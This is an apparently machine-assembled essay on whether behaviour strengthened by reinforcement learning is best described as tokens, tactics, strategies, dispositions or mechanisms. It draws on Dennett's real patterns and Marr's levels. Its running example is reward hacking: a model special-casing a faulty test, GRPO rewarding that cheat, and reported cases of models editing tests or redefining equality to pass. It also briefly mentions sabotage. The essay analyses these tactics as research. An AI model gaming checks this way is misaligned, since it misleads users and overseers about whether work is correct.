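# Levels of description for rewarded behaviour: are several true at once, or does only the mechanism count?

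## One rewarded answer and the ways to describe it

Developers train large language models on text first and then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a task, a grader gives each answer a numerical score called the reward, and a training rule adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. People then say that training "reinforced" the behaviour, but this doesn't specify what the behaviour was. A piece of code that earned a reward is a string of symbols and also a way of getting past a test. It may be an instance of a general approach to graders or a sign of a lasting trait, and some computation inside the network produced it. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether several such descriptions can be true together, or whether only an account of the internal computation describes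 what training strengthened.

### A wrong test and an answer that passes it

Suppose a model has to write a function, `is_prime`, that reports whether a number is prime. The request includes several tests, but in one of them the expected result for 7 is wrongly given as `False`, so a correct function fails it. The model writes a correct function, adds the line `if x == 7: return False`, and passes every test. Programmers call this special-casing, which means writing code that returns the expected answer for the tested inputs without solving the problem.

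*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) built tasks of this kind by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written request. The researchers told the models to follow the request, so a model could pass only by taking a shortcut. They tested finished models and gave no training rewards. If the same task were used in training, with a grader that checked only the tests, the shortcut would earn the full reward. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

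Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At least five descriptions of the episode are available:

- *Token description:* after this request and these tests, the tokens of this answer, `if x == 7: return False` among them, became more probable.
- *Tactic description:* a particular way of doing the task, writing code that special-cases the tested inputs, became more likely.
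- *Strategy description:* a general approach used across tasks, satisfying the grader instead of the request, became more likely.
- *Disposition description:* a lasting trait, willingness to cheat, became stronger.
- *Mechanistic description:* certain weights changed, and with them the features and circuits that register the clash between test and request and produce the extra line.

The mechanistic sentence above is only a sketch. A finished one would specify which weights, features or circuits produce the output, and how. A feature is a direction in a network's internal activity that tends to represent one recognisable thing, and a circuit is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

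The other four descriptions concern behaviour, and some cover more cases than others. The token description covers a single context. The tactic description also covers a sorting function with a faulty test, and the strategy description extends to an essay written to please an automatic marker. Real models can match on one description and differ on another. On tasks with contradictory tests drawn from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, Zhong and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50% of the time, but their tactics differed. GPT-5 used four tactics, each in more than 14% of its cheats: editing the tests, redefining what counts as "equal", recording earlier calls so as to answer the same input differently, and special-casing. The Claude models edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. Another language model classified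 the cheats, so these shares are approximate. The difference mattered in practice, as read-only test files worked particularly well against Opus 4.1 but did nothing to rule out special-casing.

A claim about a model's disposition also has to include the conditions under which it holds. On a set of single-function problems, stricter wording in the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, so "willing to cheat" fitted the model well only under the looser wording.

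### How the reward acts

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible output in each context. The model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Policy-gradient training raises the probability of sampled outputs with above-average reward and lowers that of the others. In symbols:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

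Here $x$ is the request with its tests, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the model's answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token, and $\theta$ is all the weights. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to that token. The gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, is the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest. The advantage $A$ is the answer's score minus the average, and when it is negative the weights move the opposite way. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over requests and sampled answers. The left-hand side is the direction in which the expected reward $J$ rises. Training takes a small step that way, samples new answers and repeats.

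*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which compares several answers to the same request. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The simplest reward, which *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) sets out, is 1 if an automatic check passes the answer and 0 if it does not. Suppose the model writes four answers to the `is_prime` request:

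| Answer | Content | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct function plus the special case for 7 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | Correct function | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | Correct function with a comment that the test for 7 is wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | A lookup table of the tested numbers and their expected results | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The mean of the rewards is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the average squared distance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.5. The formula in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) likewise divides the squared distances by the number of answers. Dividing the distances from the mean by 0.5 gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The step therefore pushes the model towards the two cheating answers and away from the two correct functions, including the one that points out the mistake.

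An answer's advantage depends on the rest of its group. If only answer 1 had passed, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each other answer's about −0.58. If all four had passed, every advantage would have been zero, so the reward would not have strengthened anything. Full GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference model. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) shows in a derivation that the step keeps the same form with both additions, so the model is still in effect imitating its own answers, with weights that can be negative.

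GRPO gives an answer's advantage to every token in it. In answer 1, the line about 7 receives +1, and so do the correct lines around it, the brackets, and any reasoning before the code. A sentence such as "the test is wrong, but the code has to pass it" would receive +1, and so would a promise to tell the user about the error, as long as the code still passed. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, object that decisive and incidental tokens get the same credit. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit-assignment methods, calls the uniform rule a crude approximation that still works for shorter outputs.

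Zhang defines the contribution of a token or step as the change in expected reward when it is swapped for an alternative and everything before it stays the same. By that measure, the line about 7 was decisive in answer 1, because the code fails without it, and the wording of a comment contributed nothing. Identifying what earned the reward therefore does not show what the reward strengthened.

Tokens in the same answer receive equal credit, but the net push on them can differ. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that credits combine wherever sampled answers share their opening tokens. If all four answers begin with the same sentence restating the task, its tokens receive +1, −1, −1 and +1, which cancel. If answers 1, 2 and 3 then share a second sentence, proposing to try divisors, while answer 4 turns to its lookup table, that second sentence receives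 +1, −1 and −1. The net push on it is downward, even though it belongs to an answer that earned a reward. The proof assumes one update per batch of answers and a loss that weights all tokens equally. Sullivan and Koller found that shared openings were common in their own training runs on mathematics problems. So even a token-level description has to take account of the whole group of answers.

Some newer methods distribute credit unevenly on purpose. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separate planning tokens, as in "let's try a different approach", from execution tokens, such as those of a calculation, and add to each planning token's credit a fifth of its absolute value. They don't divide by the standard deviation, so planning tokens would receive +0.6 in answers 1 and 4, compared with +0.5 for other tokens, and −0.4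 in answers 2 and 3, compared with −0.5. Zhao and colleagues use internal features instead. A token gains credit when the network's activity there looks more like its activity in successful answers to the same question than in failed ones. If the faulty test determined success, answers 1 and 4 would count as successful, and the extra credit would go to whatever features those two share and the correct functions lack.

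Wang and colleagues' method beat plain GRPO on most of their benchmarks, and Zhao and colleagues' method raised average scores in mathematics and coding. So planning categories and internal features both work as units for assigning credit, but that doesn't mean either is what plain GRPO strengthens when it treats all tokens alike.

### What the formula leaves open

The token description is incomplete for a language model, even though tokens are the only outputs that appear in the policy-gradient formula. The model computes its probabilities in every context with the same weights, so a training step that makes one line more probable in one context also shifts probabilities in contexts that never came up in training. The token description would be complete if the policy were a table with a separate entry for every context. Raising one entry would then leave the others unchanged, and after training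 the model would treat 7 as a special case in this task and behave as before everywhere else.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives an expression for this side effect. For small steps, the change in the model's output in any context is approximately a sum over the training samples. Each sample's contribution depends on its reward and on how similar its context is, for the model, to the one where the output changes. This similarity depends partly on the features the two contexts share inside the network. The effects on other requests do not have to cancel when the advantages add up to zero, as +1, −1, −1 and +1 do. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) makes this point about training on several kinds of task at once.

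The formula is therefore compatible with very different outcomes. If the update carries over only to near copies of the `is_prime` request, little beyond the token description will be true. If it carries over to coding tasks with visible tests in general, the tactic description will also be true, and if it carries over more widely still, the strategy description could be true too. Finding out which happened requires testing the trained model or looking inside it.

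The formula determines the step for every weight, but that doesn't prove the mechanistic description right either. A list of several billion small changes is only part of a mechanistic description, because it doesn't explain how the changed weights produce the special case for 7. Researchers have to work that out separately, and they may fail.

### Pluralism and the privileged-mechanism view

Pluralism is the view that descriptions at several levels can all be true of one reinforced behaviour. Its defenders draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of real patterns, regularities that let us describe data more briefly than by listing them, and on the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis. Answers 1 and 4 show why the view is attractive, since they share few tokens but both special-case the tested inputs. If the trained model writes more code like this in new tasks, the tactic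 became more likely, whatever circuits produce it. A pluralist should still reject false descriptions, such as the strategy and disposition descriptions if the model special-cases only when asked for `is_prime`.

On the privileged-mechanism view, only the mechanistic description captures what training reinforced, or at least it takes precedence when the descriptions conflict. Training changed only the weights, and those weights determine what the model does in a new task, while categories such as "cheating" come from the people who read the output. Two networks could write the same four answers and receive the same rewards, yet behave differently afterwards because they computed the answers differently.

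The alignment researcher Alex Turner took a position of this kind in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that thinking of training as selecting policies for high reward skips over this process. He keeps selection reasoning as a source of hypotheses about what might go wrong, which should then be checked for mechanistic plausibility. The essay's revision shows how hard it is to get the mechanistic claim right. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as not true in general for policy-gradient methods, and wrote instead that reward gives more weight to certain kinds of actions in certain kinds of situations. The new claim itself describes behaviour, and it sorts actions into kinds, as tactic and strategy descriptions do. Turner adds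 that he had not yet analysed the case at issue here, a language model that goes through reinforcement learning after pretraining.

People who put mechanism first may be making stronger or weaker claims. The strongest is that only mechanistic descriptions are true. Anyone who holds this view must treat "the model became more likely to special-case" as false, or as loose talk, even if the measured rate of special-casing rose from one task in twenty to one in two. They must also explain why that description predicts the next measurement so well.

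A more moderate claim is that higher-level descriptions can be true, but that the mechanism determines which is right when they conflict. Suppose one researcher thinks that training strengthened special-casing and nothing broader, and another thinks that it strengthened satisfying the grader in general. Both accounts fit everything the model did in training, but they make different predictions about an essay task with an automatic marker and no tests. The second researcher expects the model to write essays for the marker, and the first expects no change. If an investigator found that the update had strengthened only a circuit that responds to test code, someone who held the moderate claim would conclude that the first researcher was right before seeing any essays. A pluralist can reply that the circuit is evidence about what the model will write, but that which account is right depends on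 the essays it actually writes.

The mildest claim is that mechanism is a useful addition to the other descriptions. Knowledge of features and circuits might explain why a tactic spread as far as it did, or help predict behaviour that no test has yet elicited. A pluralist can accept this claim because it gives mechanism no authority over the other descriptions. Finding the circuit behind special-casing therefore does not by itself count against pluralism.

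## Dennett's real patterns and the case for several true descriptions

Philosophers of mind were arguing about a similar question long before language models existed. People predict one another's behaviour by attributing beliefs and wishes, while neuroscientists describe cells and signals. Philosophers asked whether beliefs exist if nothing in the brain corresponds neatly to each one. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends what he calls mild realism, the view that beliefs are real because they are regularities in behaviour that let observers predict it with far less effort. The argument is not specific to beliefs, and Dennett develops it first for rows of printed dots.

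### Bars, noise and the compression test

Dennett used one program to print six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, the program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black bars, a pattern Dennett calls "bar code". It also corrupted some of the dots at random. About one dot in a hundred is wrong in frame D, and one in four in frame A. In frame F it is one in two, and nobody can see any bars.

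Dennett makes precise what it means for the bars to be real by counting the bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to send a frame to someone else. A dot-by-dot description, which he calls the bit map, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. A sender can also describe the bars and then list the wrong dots. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random when no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Building on this definition, Dennett says that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the bit map, even if nobody has thought of it yet.

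How much a pattern saves depends on its exceptions. If a share $p$ of the items are exceptions, an efficient code needs about

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per item to identify them. $H$ is 0 when there are no exceptions and 1 when half the items are exceptions. Dennett gives no such figures, but by this standard formula the wrong dots cost about 73 bits in frame D, 730 in frame A and 900 in frame F. So the bars are a real pattern in frame A, though they save less than a fifth of the bit map. In frame F they save nothing, even though the same program made it. What counts is order in the data, whatever the intentions of the person who wrote the program.

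Someone could cheat by naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter. Dennett answers that the names must belong to a general system, and a system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame needs names 900 bits long. The bits needed to specify the vocabulary have to be counted along with the bits in the message.

Dennett also makes bars by a nearly opposite process. He scatters black dots around five centres, so that black shades gradually into white. He picks vertical strips three dots high at random and gives all three dots the colour of the majority. After many rounds, this produces sharp edges that no one drew. The bars in these frames more often end a dot too early or too late, so a careful observer could tell them from the earlier frames. Dennett argues that it can be rational to describe both as bar code and ignore the difference. That seems right for most purposes, but anyone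 betting on the dots at the edges would want to know which process made the frame.

Dennett uses betting to explain how two people can see different patterns in the same data. Jones predicts the next dot with a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown may say that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones can reply that his predictions take less work, and that he places more bets and is getting just as rich. Which pattern to use depends on how quickly a person can apply it, how dangerous mistakes are and how much calculation they can do. Engineers make the same trade-off when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

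### Gliders, chess and the three stances

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are each on or off. Its entire physics is one rule, which sets each cell's next state according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next step. With any other number, it is off.

Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider is a shape of five cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. An eater can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. At the level of cells nothing moves, since each cell only switches on or off. But a person who thinks in gliders and eaters can predict a great deal without computing the state of any cell, as long as no debris gets in the way.

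In principle people could build a general-purpose computer out of such parts and program it to play chess. One published estimate puts a self-reproducing version at about 10 trillion cells. Dennett describes three ways of predicting what it will do:

- From the *physical stance*, an observer applies the rule to every cell, and never errs.
- From the *design stance*, an observer treats the grid as a machine with parts or symbols and assumes that it works as built.
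- From the *intentional stance*, an observer treats it as a chess player trying to reach checkmate, and works out the best move.

Someone who takes the intentional stance can try to predict the result by working through a chess problem in their head, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction may be wrong, because the program may play badly or debris may break the machine.

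This example is the best argument in the paper against the claim that only mechanistic descriptions are true. It shows that people can have reason to talk about tactics and strategies even when they fully understand the mechanism. An observer of the Game of Life can know its simple, exact rule and see every cell, but would still miss something about the grid if they didn't notice that it was playing chess.

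But the example also shows that a description can be more efficient because it saves computation, not only because it is shorter. The starting grid and the rule together are a very short record of everything that will ever happen on the grid, but predicting what happens from them takes more computation than predicting it in terms of gliders and chess. Language models raise both issues. A model with seven billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits to write down, and anyone who has the file still has to run the model to find out what it does.

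In his last footnote, Dennett concedes that when the stances yield different predictions, the physical stance trumps the design stance, and the design stance trumps the intentional stance. He adds that relying on the more basic stance means losing generality and usually requires an impossible amount of calculation. This comes close to the moderate privileged-mechanism claim, on which mechanism decides when descriptions disagree. But the concession is about which particular prediction will be right. If a complete calculation shows that the chess machine will blunder on its next move, the person who predicted a good move is wrong about that move, but it doesn't follow that the machine wasn't playing chess.

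A pluralist about rewarded behaviour doesn't have to claim that language models have beliefs. The tactic description, "writes code that special-cases the tested inputs", is closer to "a glider moves diagonally" than to "White wants to win the queen", because it describes a pattern without attributing a desire. The strategy and disposition descriptions, which refer to satisfying graders and being willing to cheat, rely on the intentional stance. Someone could therefore accept Dennett's argument for tactics but doubt it for dispositions.

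### When two observers disagree

Brown's dot pattern refines Jones's, so the two hardly conflict. Dennett makes a more radical claim about a case in which Brown and Jones interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Their accounts agree on most points and differ on some. Over the years, both interpreters predict well and treat their failures as noise. Sometimes only Brown is right and sometimes only Jones. Dennett holds that if their successes follow no pattern that either could use to improve, there may be no deeper fact that makes one account the description of Ella's real beliefs.

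The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such rival accounts to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for one temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison is too mild, because a Fahrenheit reading never contradicts the matching Celsius reading, while Brown and Jones may make opposite predictions even about whether Ella will kill herself. He accepts that a detailed look at the last moments before her decision would show whose prediction was right, and that a detailed enough look earlier might have shown it too. But that would mean leaving the intentional stance, and he doesn't think one such failure refutes a scheme that predicts well overall. He also allows that some interpretations are wrong. If Jones can save his account only by inventing ever stranger beliefs for Ella, such as a belief that the bullets were chocolates, he should give it up.

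Pluralism about trained models requires only that two descriptions can each capture patterns in the same behaviour, with different amounts of effort and over different ranges. This is more modest than the radical claim.

### Counting bits for rewarded behaviour

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a trained model goes through 1,000 coding episodes, and half of its answers are hacks and the other half are honest. Someone who already has the tasks receives a record showing only which answers were hacks. A plain list takes one bit per episode, or 1,000 bits.

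The tactic rule is that the model special-cases the tested inputs if the request shows the tests, and otherwise writes honest code. Suppose half the requests show the tests, the rule takes 50 bits to state, and 5% of episodes are exceptions. $H(0.05)$ is about 0.286, so the exceptions take 286 bits and the total is 336.

Suppose the record grows to 10,000 episodes across ten kinds of task, including coding, and hacks again make up half the answers in each. The tactic rule doesn't apply to essays or data analysis, so the 9,000 episodes outside coding still need a plain list, which brings the total to 9,336 bits.

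The disposition rule is "the model cheats when the check is easy to fool, and otherwise answers honestly." Suppose it takes 20 bits to state and has exceptions in 15% of cases in every kind of task. $H(0.15)$ is about 0.610, so the exceptions take roughly 6,098 bits to specify, for a total of about 6,118.

| Description | 1,000 coding episodes | All 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
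| Tactic rule | 336 bits | 9,336 bits |
| Disposition rule | 630 bits | 6,118 bits |
| Tactic rule for coding, disposition rule elsewhere | 336 bits | 5,845 bits |

The tactic rule gives the shorter description of the coding episodes, and the disposition rule gives the shorter description of the whole record. By Dennett's test, both are real patterns. The tactic rule is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often a coding assistant will cheat, because it is wrong in 50 of the 1,000 coding episodes, compared with 150 for the disposition rule. The tactic rule doesn't help a developer who is about to use the same model for essays.

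The combined description in the last row of the table is shorter than either rule alone, though its length leaves out the few bits needed to mark which rule applies where. The tactic rule does better in coding and the disposition rule does better elsewhere, so an observer can improve by combining them. Brown and Jones could not do this with Ella. The best description in the example is therefore not a matter of taste, and it contains both rules.

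The disposition rule would save nothing without its conditions, because a prediction that the model always cheats would be wrong in half the episodes.

If the disposition rule had 45% exceptions outside coding, it would save less than 1% on those tasks, and hardly anyone would call the disposition a pattern worth naming. The calculation shows how two descriptions could both pass the test and which measurements would count against one of them, but it doesn't show that pluralism is true of any actual model.

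### Does compression make patterns too cheap?

Any data set can be split into pattern and noise in endlessly many ways, and many of these splits will save a few bits. For example, the rule "the model special-cases visible tests up to episode 1,000 and does the opposite afterwards" fits the 1,000 coding episodes exactly as well as the tactic rule and is only slightly longer. It is still shorter than the plain list, so it describes a real pattern in the record if Dennett's definition is read literally, but no one would accept it as an account of what training reinforced.

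James Ladyman and Don Ross tighten the definition of a real pattern in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They require the pattern to be projectible, which means that it holds in new cases as well as the ones it was drawn from. It must also carry information that no physically possible device could get from a simpler real pattern. They measure simplicity by logical depth, which is roughly the computing time needed to unpack a compact description into the data. This measure takes account of the computation that prediction requires, which the Game of Life illustrates.

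The rule with the switch at episode 1,000 fails the projectibility condition if the model still special-cases in episode 1,001. A rule that the model special-cases "in coding tasks about prime numbers" would be redundant if the general tactic rule covered those tasks equally well. In the invented example, the tactic and disposition rules would both meet the second condition, because each captures something the other misses. Finding out whether they are projectible requires testing them on new episodes beyond the original 10,000.

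Ladyman and Ross apply their account to everything, including physics. They hold that there is no fundamental level of things that exist more fully than patterns do. If they are right, circuits and weights are real patterns too, and a mechanistic description is not truer merely because it describes smaller parts.

In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse (2021) instead judges a pattern by how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as an instance of it. When a system instantiates a pattern well, a short program can compute the interpretation. If the program must be long and full of special provisions, much of the order comes from the interpreter. Millhouse makes this criterion precise with formal measures of simplicity and similarity, and intends the result as a firmer realism than Dennett's.

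This shows that the bit count above was incomplete, because it began after somebody had sorted every answer into "hack" or "honest". For special-casing, a fairly short program might do the sorting, since it could look for branches that return a fixed value for a tested input. Recognising "cheating" across essays, code and data analysis probably takes a much longer program, with many judgement calls. *ImpossibleBench* used another language model just to classify the coding cheats. So 20 bits are enough to state the disposition rule only for people who already share the concept of cheating. If the classifier needs a separate clause for every kind of task, the disposition starts to look like ten tactics under one name.

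### Realism or usefulness

A critic may accept all this and still say that these patterns are merely convenient. Dennett refuses to choose between "realism" and "instrumentalism" (the view that theories are only tools for prediction) and says his position is clearer than either label. That can look evasive, but his paper provides material for a reply.

Dennett contrasts real patterns with those of astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns in events. He remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them. An observer's interests determine which patterns they look for and how much error they will tolerate, but not whether bets on those patterns succeed. Dennett also points out that a nautical chart is more useful than a road map of Kansas for sailing off Maine, because the chart represents the coast correctly.

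Another part of Dennett's argument concerns causes. A "Free Lunch" sign draws more people to a restaurant in New York than it would in Tokyo, and changing its colour or typeface matters less than changing what passers-by take it to mean. Dennett concludes that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power, which experiments can test by varying one thing at a time. The same applies to language models. When Zhong and colleagues made the wording of the request stricter, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell sharply. A description of when the model cheats was enough to guide the intervention, without knowledge of the circuits involved.

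Philosophers who want more than this disagree about what is missing. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, which the noisy pattern in behaviour reflects imperfectly. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett calls both positions premature. He concedes to Churchland that a description at the lowest level will always account for more of the noise, but says few people will switch to it if it is hardly shorter than the bit map.

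For a language model, Fodor's condition amounts to the testable hypothesis that a single internal structure underlies "willing to cheat". A pluralist can hope that researchers find one, but holds that the disposition could still be real if many separate structures produced it together.

### Grammar as a test case

Linguists and philosophers recently debated whether Dennett's account fits language models. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that grammatical structure is a real pattern in what the models write, even though nobody built grammar into them.

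Their main example is agreement between subject and verb. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should find "are" more probable than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2 (2019) gave the correct form the higher probability in all but a few of the test sentences. Researchers have to hold the rest of the sentence fixed to see this pattern, because raw probabilities also depend on how common the words are. GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$, but the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", whose words are rarer, only about $2^{-55}$. A token description that recorded every probability would therefore contain the agreement pattern without making it visible.

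Futrell and Mahowald expect the mechanisms behind agreement to be messy, with parts that match "subject" or "plural" only roughly, but they don't think this would make grammar an illusion. Someone who explained agreement only in terms of circuits, with no notion of a subject, would be like an alien who predicts human movements from atomic physics without realising that a person wants coffee. Futrell and Mahowald don't think the reality of grammar depends on what the mechanisms turn out to be, but they still want researchers to find them, and regard this as perhaps the great challenge of cognitive science.

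The journal printed replies from other researchers, including Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman, who co-wrote *Every Thing Must Go*. According to Futrell and Mahowald's summary in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Nefdt and Ladyman ask whether the patterns are in the language or in the head, and suggest that the original article had the account partly backwards. In the Game of Life a simple rule produces complicated patterns, whereas the article has complicated machinery producing simple ones.

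Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are the better comparison. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably no one thing in the head that corresponds to the belief. This answer fits Dennett's test, which allows a simple pattern to have a complicated underlying process. Where the pattern is remains a good question, and it applies to reward hacking too. A record full of special-casing might reflect the choice of tasks as much as the model, for instance if every task happened to display its tests. A claim about a disposition is supposed to be about the model, including what it would do with tasks nobody has given it. Ladyman and Nefdt use a similar standard in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*. They judge language models to be good models of some aspects of language in so far as they capture its modal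 structure, which covers what is possible or necessary in the language as well as what has occurred.

In a commentary printed with Futrell and Mahowald's article, the philosopher Raphaël Millière is sympathetic but thinks the notion of a "real pattern" is too broad. Many stable statistical regularities qualify, while a grammar is traditionally a hypothesis about an algorithm, a particular sequence of steps. He proposes testing such hypotheses by intervening on the model. Researchers run it on a sentence with a singular subject and again on one with a plural subject, then copy part of the internal activity from the plural run into the singular run. If that part carries the subject's number, the hypothesis predicts that the model will switch to the plural verb, and that it will do so across many sentences.

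Millière recognises that this approach can also accept descriptions too easily, because with a contrived enough mapping any network can be said to implement any algorithm. He would therefore allow only fairly simple mappings and require correct predictions for new interventions and unfamiliar inputs. Millhouse's criterion and Ladyman and Ross's requirement of projectibility place much the same two restrictions on patterns in general. So a description of the inside of a network needs the same safeguards as a description of its behaviour.

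In their response, Futrell and Mahowald welcome the method but doubt that it will often single out one algorithm as the real one. They point out that an overly flexible interpretation method can find structure that isn't there, and that brains don't implement tidy algorithms either. The disagreement is partly about how future experiments will turn out. If Millière is right, researchers will sometimes be able to look inside the system to choose between two descriptions that fit the same behaviour. That would strengthen the case for consulting mechanism, though they would find an algorithm there, which is itself an abstract description that many different circuits could satisfy.

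### Prediction in new conditions

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, have a practical reason to distrust patterns in behaviour. A developer needs to know what a model will do after release, when it has new tools, new users and perhaps less supervision. All the successful predictions so far, like Jones's winning bets, come from earlier conditions, and the pattern behind them may not continue. Suppose a model cheats whenever it can see the tests, and the developer evaluates it only on tasks with hidden tests. "The model writes honest code" would compress that record almost perfectly, but would fail as soon as a customer pasted in a test file.

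The pluralist can reply that this objection applies to any description based on narrow evidence. "The model writes honest code" was true of tasks with hidden tests, and the mistake was to extend it to other tasks. A mechanistic description drawn from the same tasks could mislead in the same way, because it would omit any circuit that was inactive during the evaluation. Millière concedes this by demanding unfamiliar inputs. The remedy in both cases is to vary the conditions that are likely to matter and see which descriptions still hold.

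I find no fault with this reply as a defence of the claim that several descriptions can be true.

It is weaker against someone who wants early warning. Dennett grants that enough detail about Ella might have let someone predict what she would do while both interpreters were still treating the signs as noise. Looking inside a model might likewise reveal a response to visible tests before any customer triggers it.

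The compression test also treats all exceptions alike. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of a model's 10,000 answers contain deliberate sabotage. Identifying them adds only about 114 bits to the record, so a rule that ignores them compresses the record almost as well as one that predicts them. Those ten answers may matter more to a developer than all the rest. Dennett lists the danger of errors among the reasons for preferring one pattern to another, so a pluralist can search for rare and harmful behaviour first, but the bit count alone gives no reason to do so.

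## Marr's levels and the different questions they answer

Pluralists draw on Marr as well as Dennett. Marr (1982) asked what it takes to understand a machine completely. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, he describes how he lost faith in explaining the brain through its nerve cells alone. His own early theory treated the cerebellum as a memory for motor skills, but he came to think that even if it was right, it didn't explain how to program a mechanical arm. Finding a cell that fired only at the sight of one's grandmother would have been little better, because it would not explain why or how other cells make it do so. These explanations lacked an account of the task itself, separate from the cells that carry it out.

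### The cash register

Marr explains his three levels with a supermarket cash register. The *computational level* concerns what the register computes and why. The register adds, and Marr derives addition from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the items shouldn't matter, paying for the goods in two piles shouldn't change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr says that these conditions define addition. Strictly, a register that went back to zero after 99 cents would also meet them all. A further condition would rule this out, for example that adding a one-cent sweet to any purchase always raises the total by one cent.

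The *algorithmic level* covers how the register represents numbers and what procedure it follows. It could represent thirty-seven as 37 or, in binary, as 100101. With decimal numerals, it can add the rightmost digits first and carry. The *implementational level* covers what physically performs the procedure, which could be wires and transistors or a child with a pencil.

Marr describes the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". The task and the hardware both influence the choice of algorithm, but still allow many different ones. Some phenomena belong mainly to one level. Afterimages, such as the spot you see after staring at a light bulb, are largely a matter of physical mechanism. But when a line drawing of a cube seems to flip, few people would accept an explanation that mentioned nerve cells but not the two solid shapes that fit the drawing. The framework doesn't depend on having exactly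 three levels, and Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had listed four "nearly independent" ones, with an extra level between algorithm and hardware.

### Question and breadth

The descriptions of the `is_prime` answer do not fully match Marr's levels. Satisfying the grader sounds like a goal, special-casing like a procedure, and circuits like hardware, but special-casing is a property of the code that the model writes. The code's algorithm might be trial division with an exception for 7, but the network that wrote it has a different algorithm. One network might copy the expected results out of the request, while another might draft an honest solution, predict that it will fail and add a patch. The tactic description is true of both, so it does not specify the network's own algorithm.

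Satisfying the grader does concern what the model does and why, but so do the other behavioural descriptions. Even the token description states a small part of what the model computes. The four behavioural descriptions differ mainly in breadth, which runs from a single context to every situation in which the model could cheat, whereas Marr's levels differ in the question they answer. At each breadth, a researcher can ask all of Marr's questions. The procedures in this table are possibilities, not findings:

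| Breadth | What does the model do, and why? | By what procedure? | In what material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This request only | Writes the line about 7, which makes the code pass | Copies `False` from the faulty test | The weights and activity behind that line |
| Coding tasks with visible tests | Writes code that returns the expected results, which the check rewards | Drafts a solution, compares it with the tests and patches the differences | Circuits that operate across such tasks |
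| Any task with a grader | Produces what the grader scores highly | Represents the grader and works out what it would accept, or follows a separate habit for each kind of task | One shared circuit or many separate ones |

In a footnote to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction, calling levels of abstraction, such as neurons, circuits and modules, "orthogonal" to Marr's levels of explanation. Abstraction is how much detail a description leaves out, which isn't quite the same as breadth, but the warning against confusing two scales applies to both. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, instead equates Marr's computational level with behaviour and splits his implementational level into three. On that reading too, the token, tactic, strategy and disposition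 descriptions all fall on one level.

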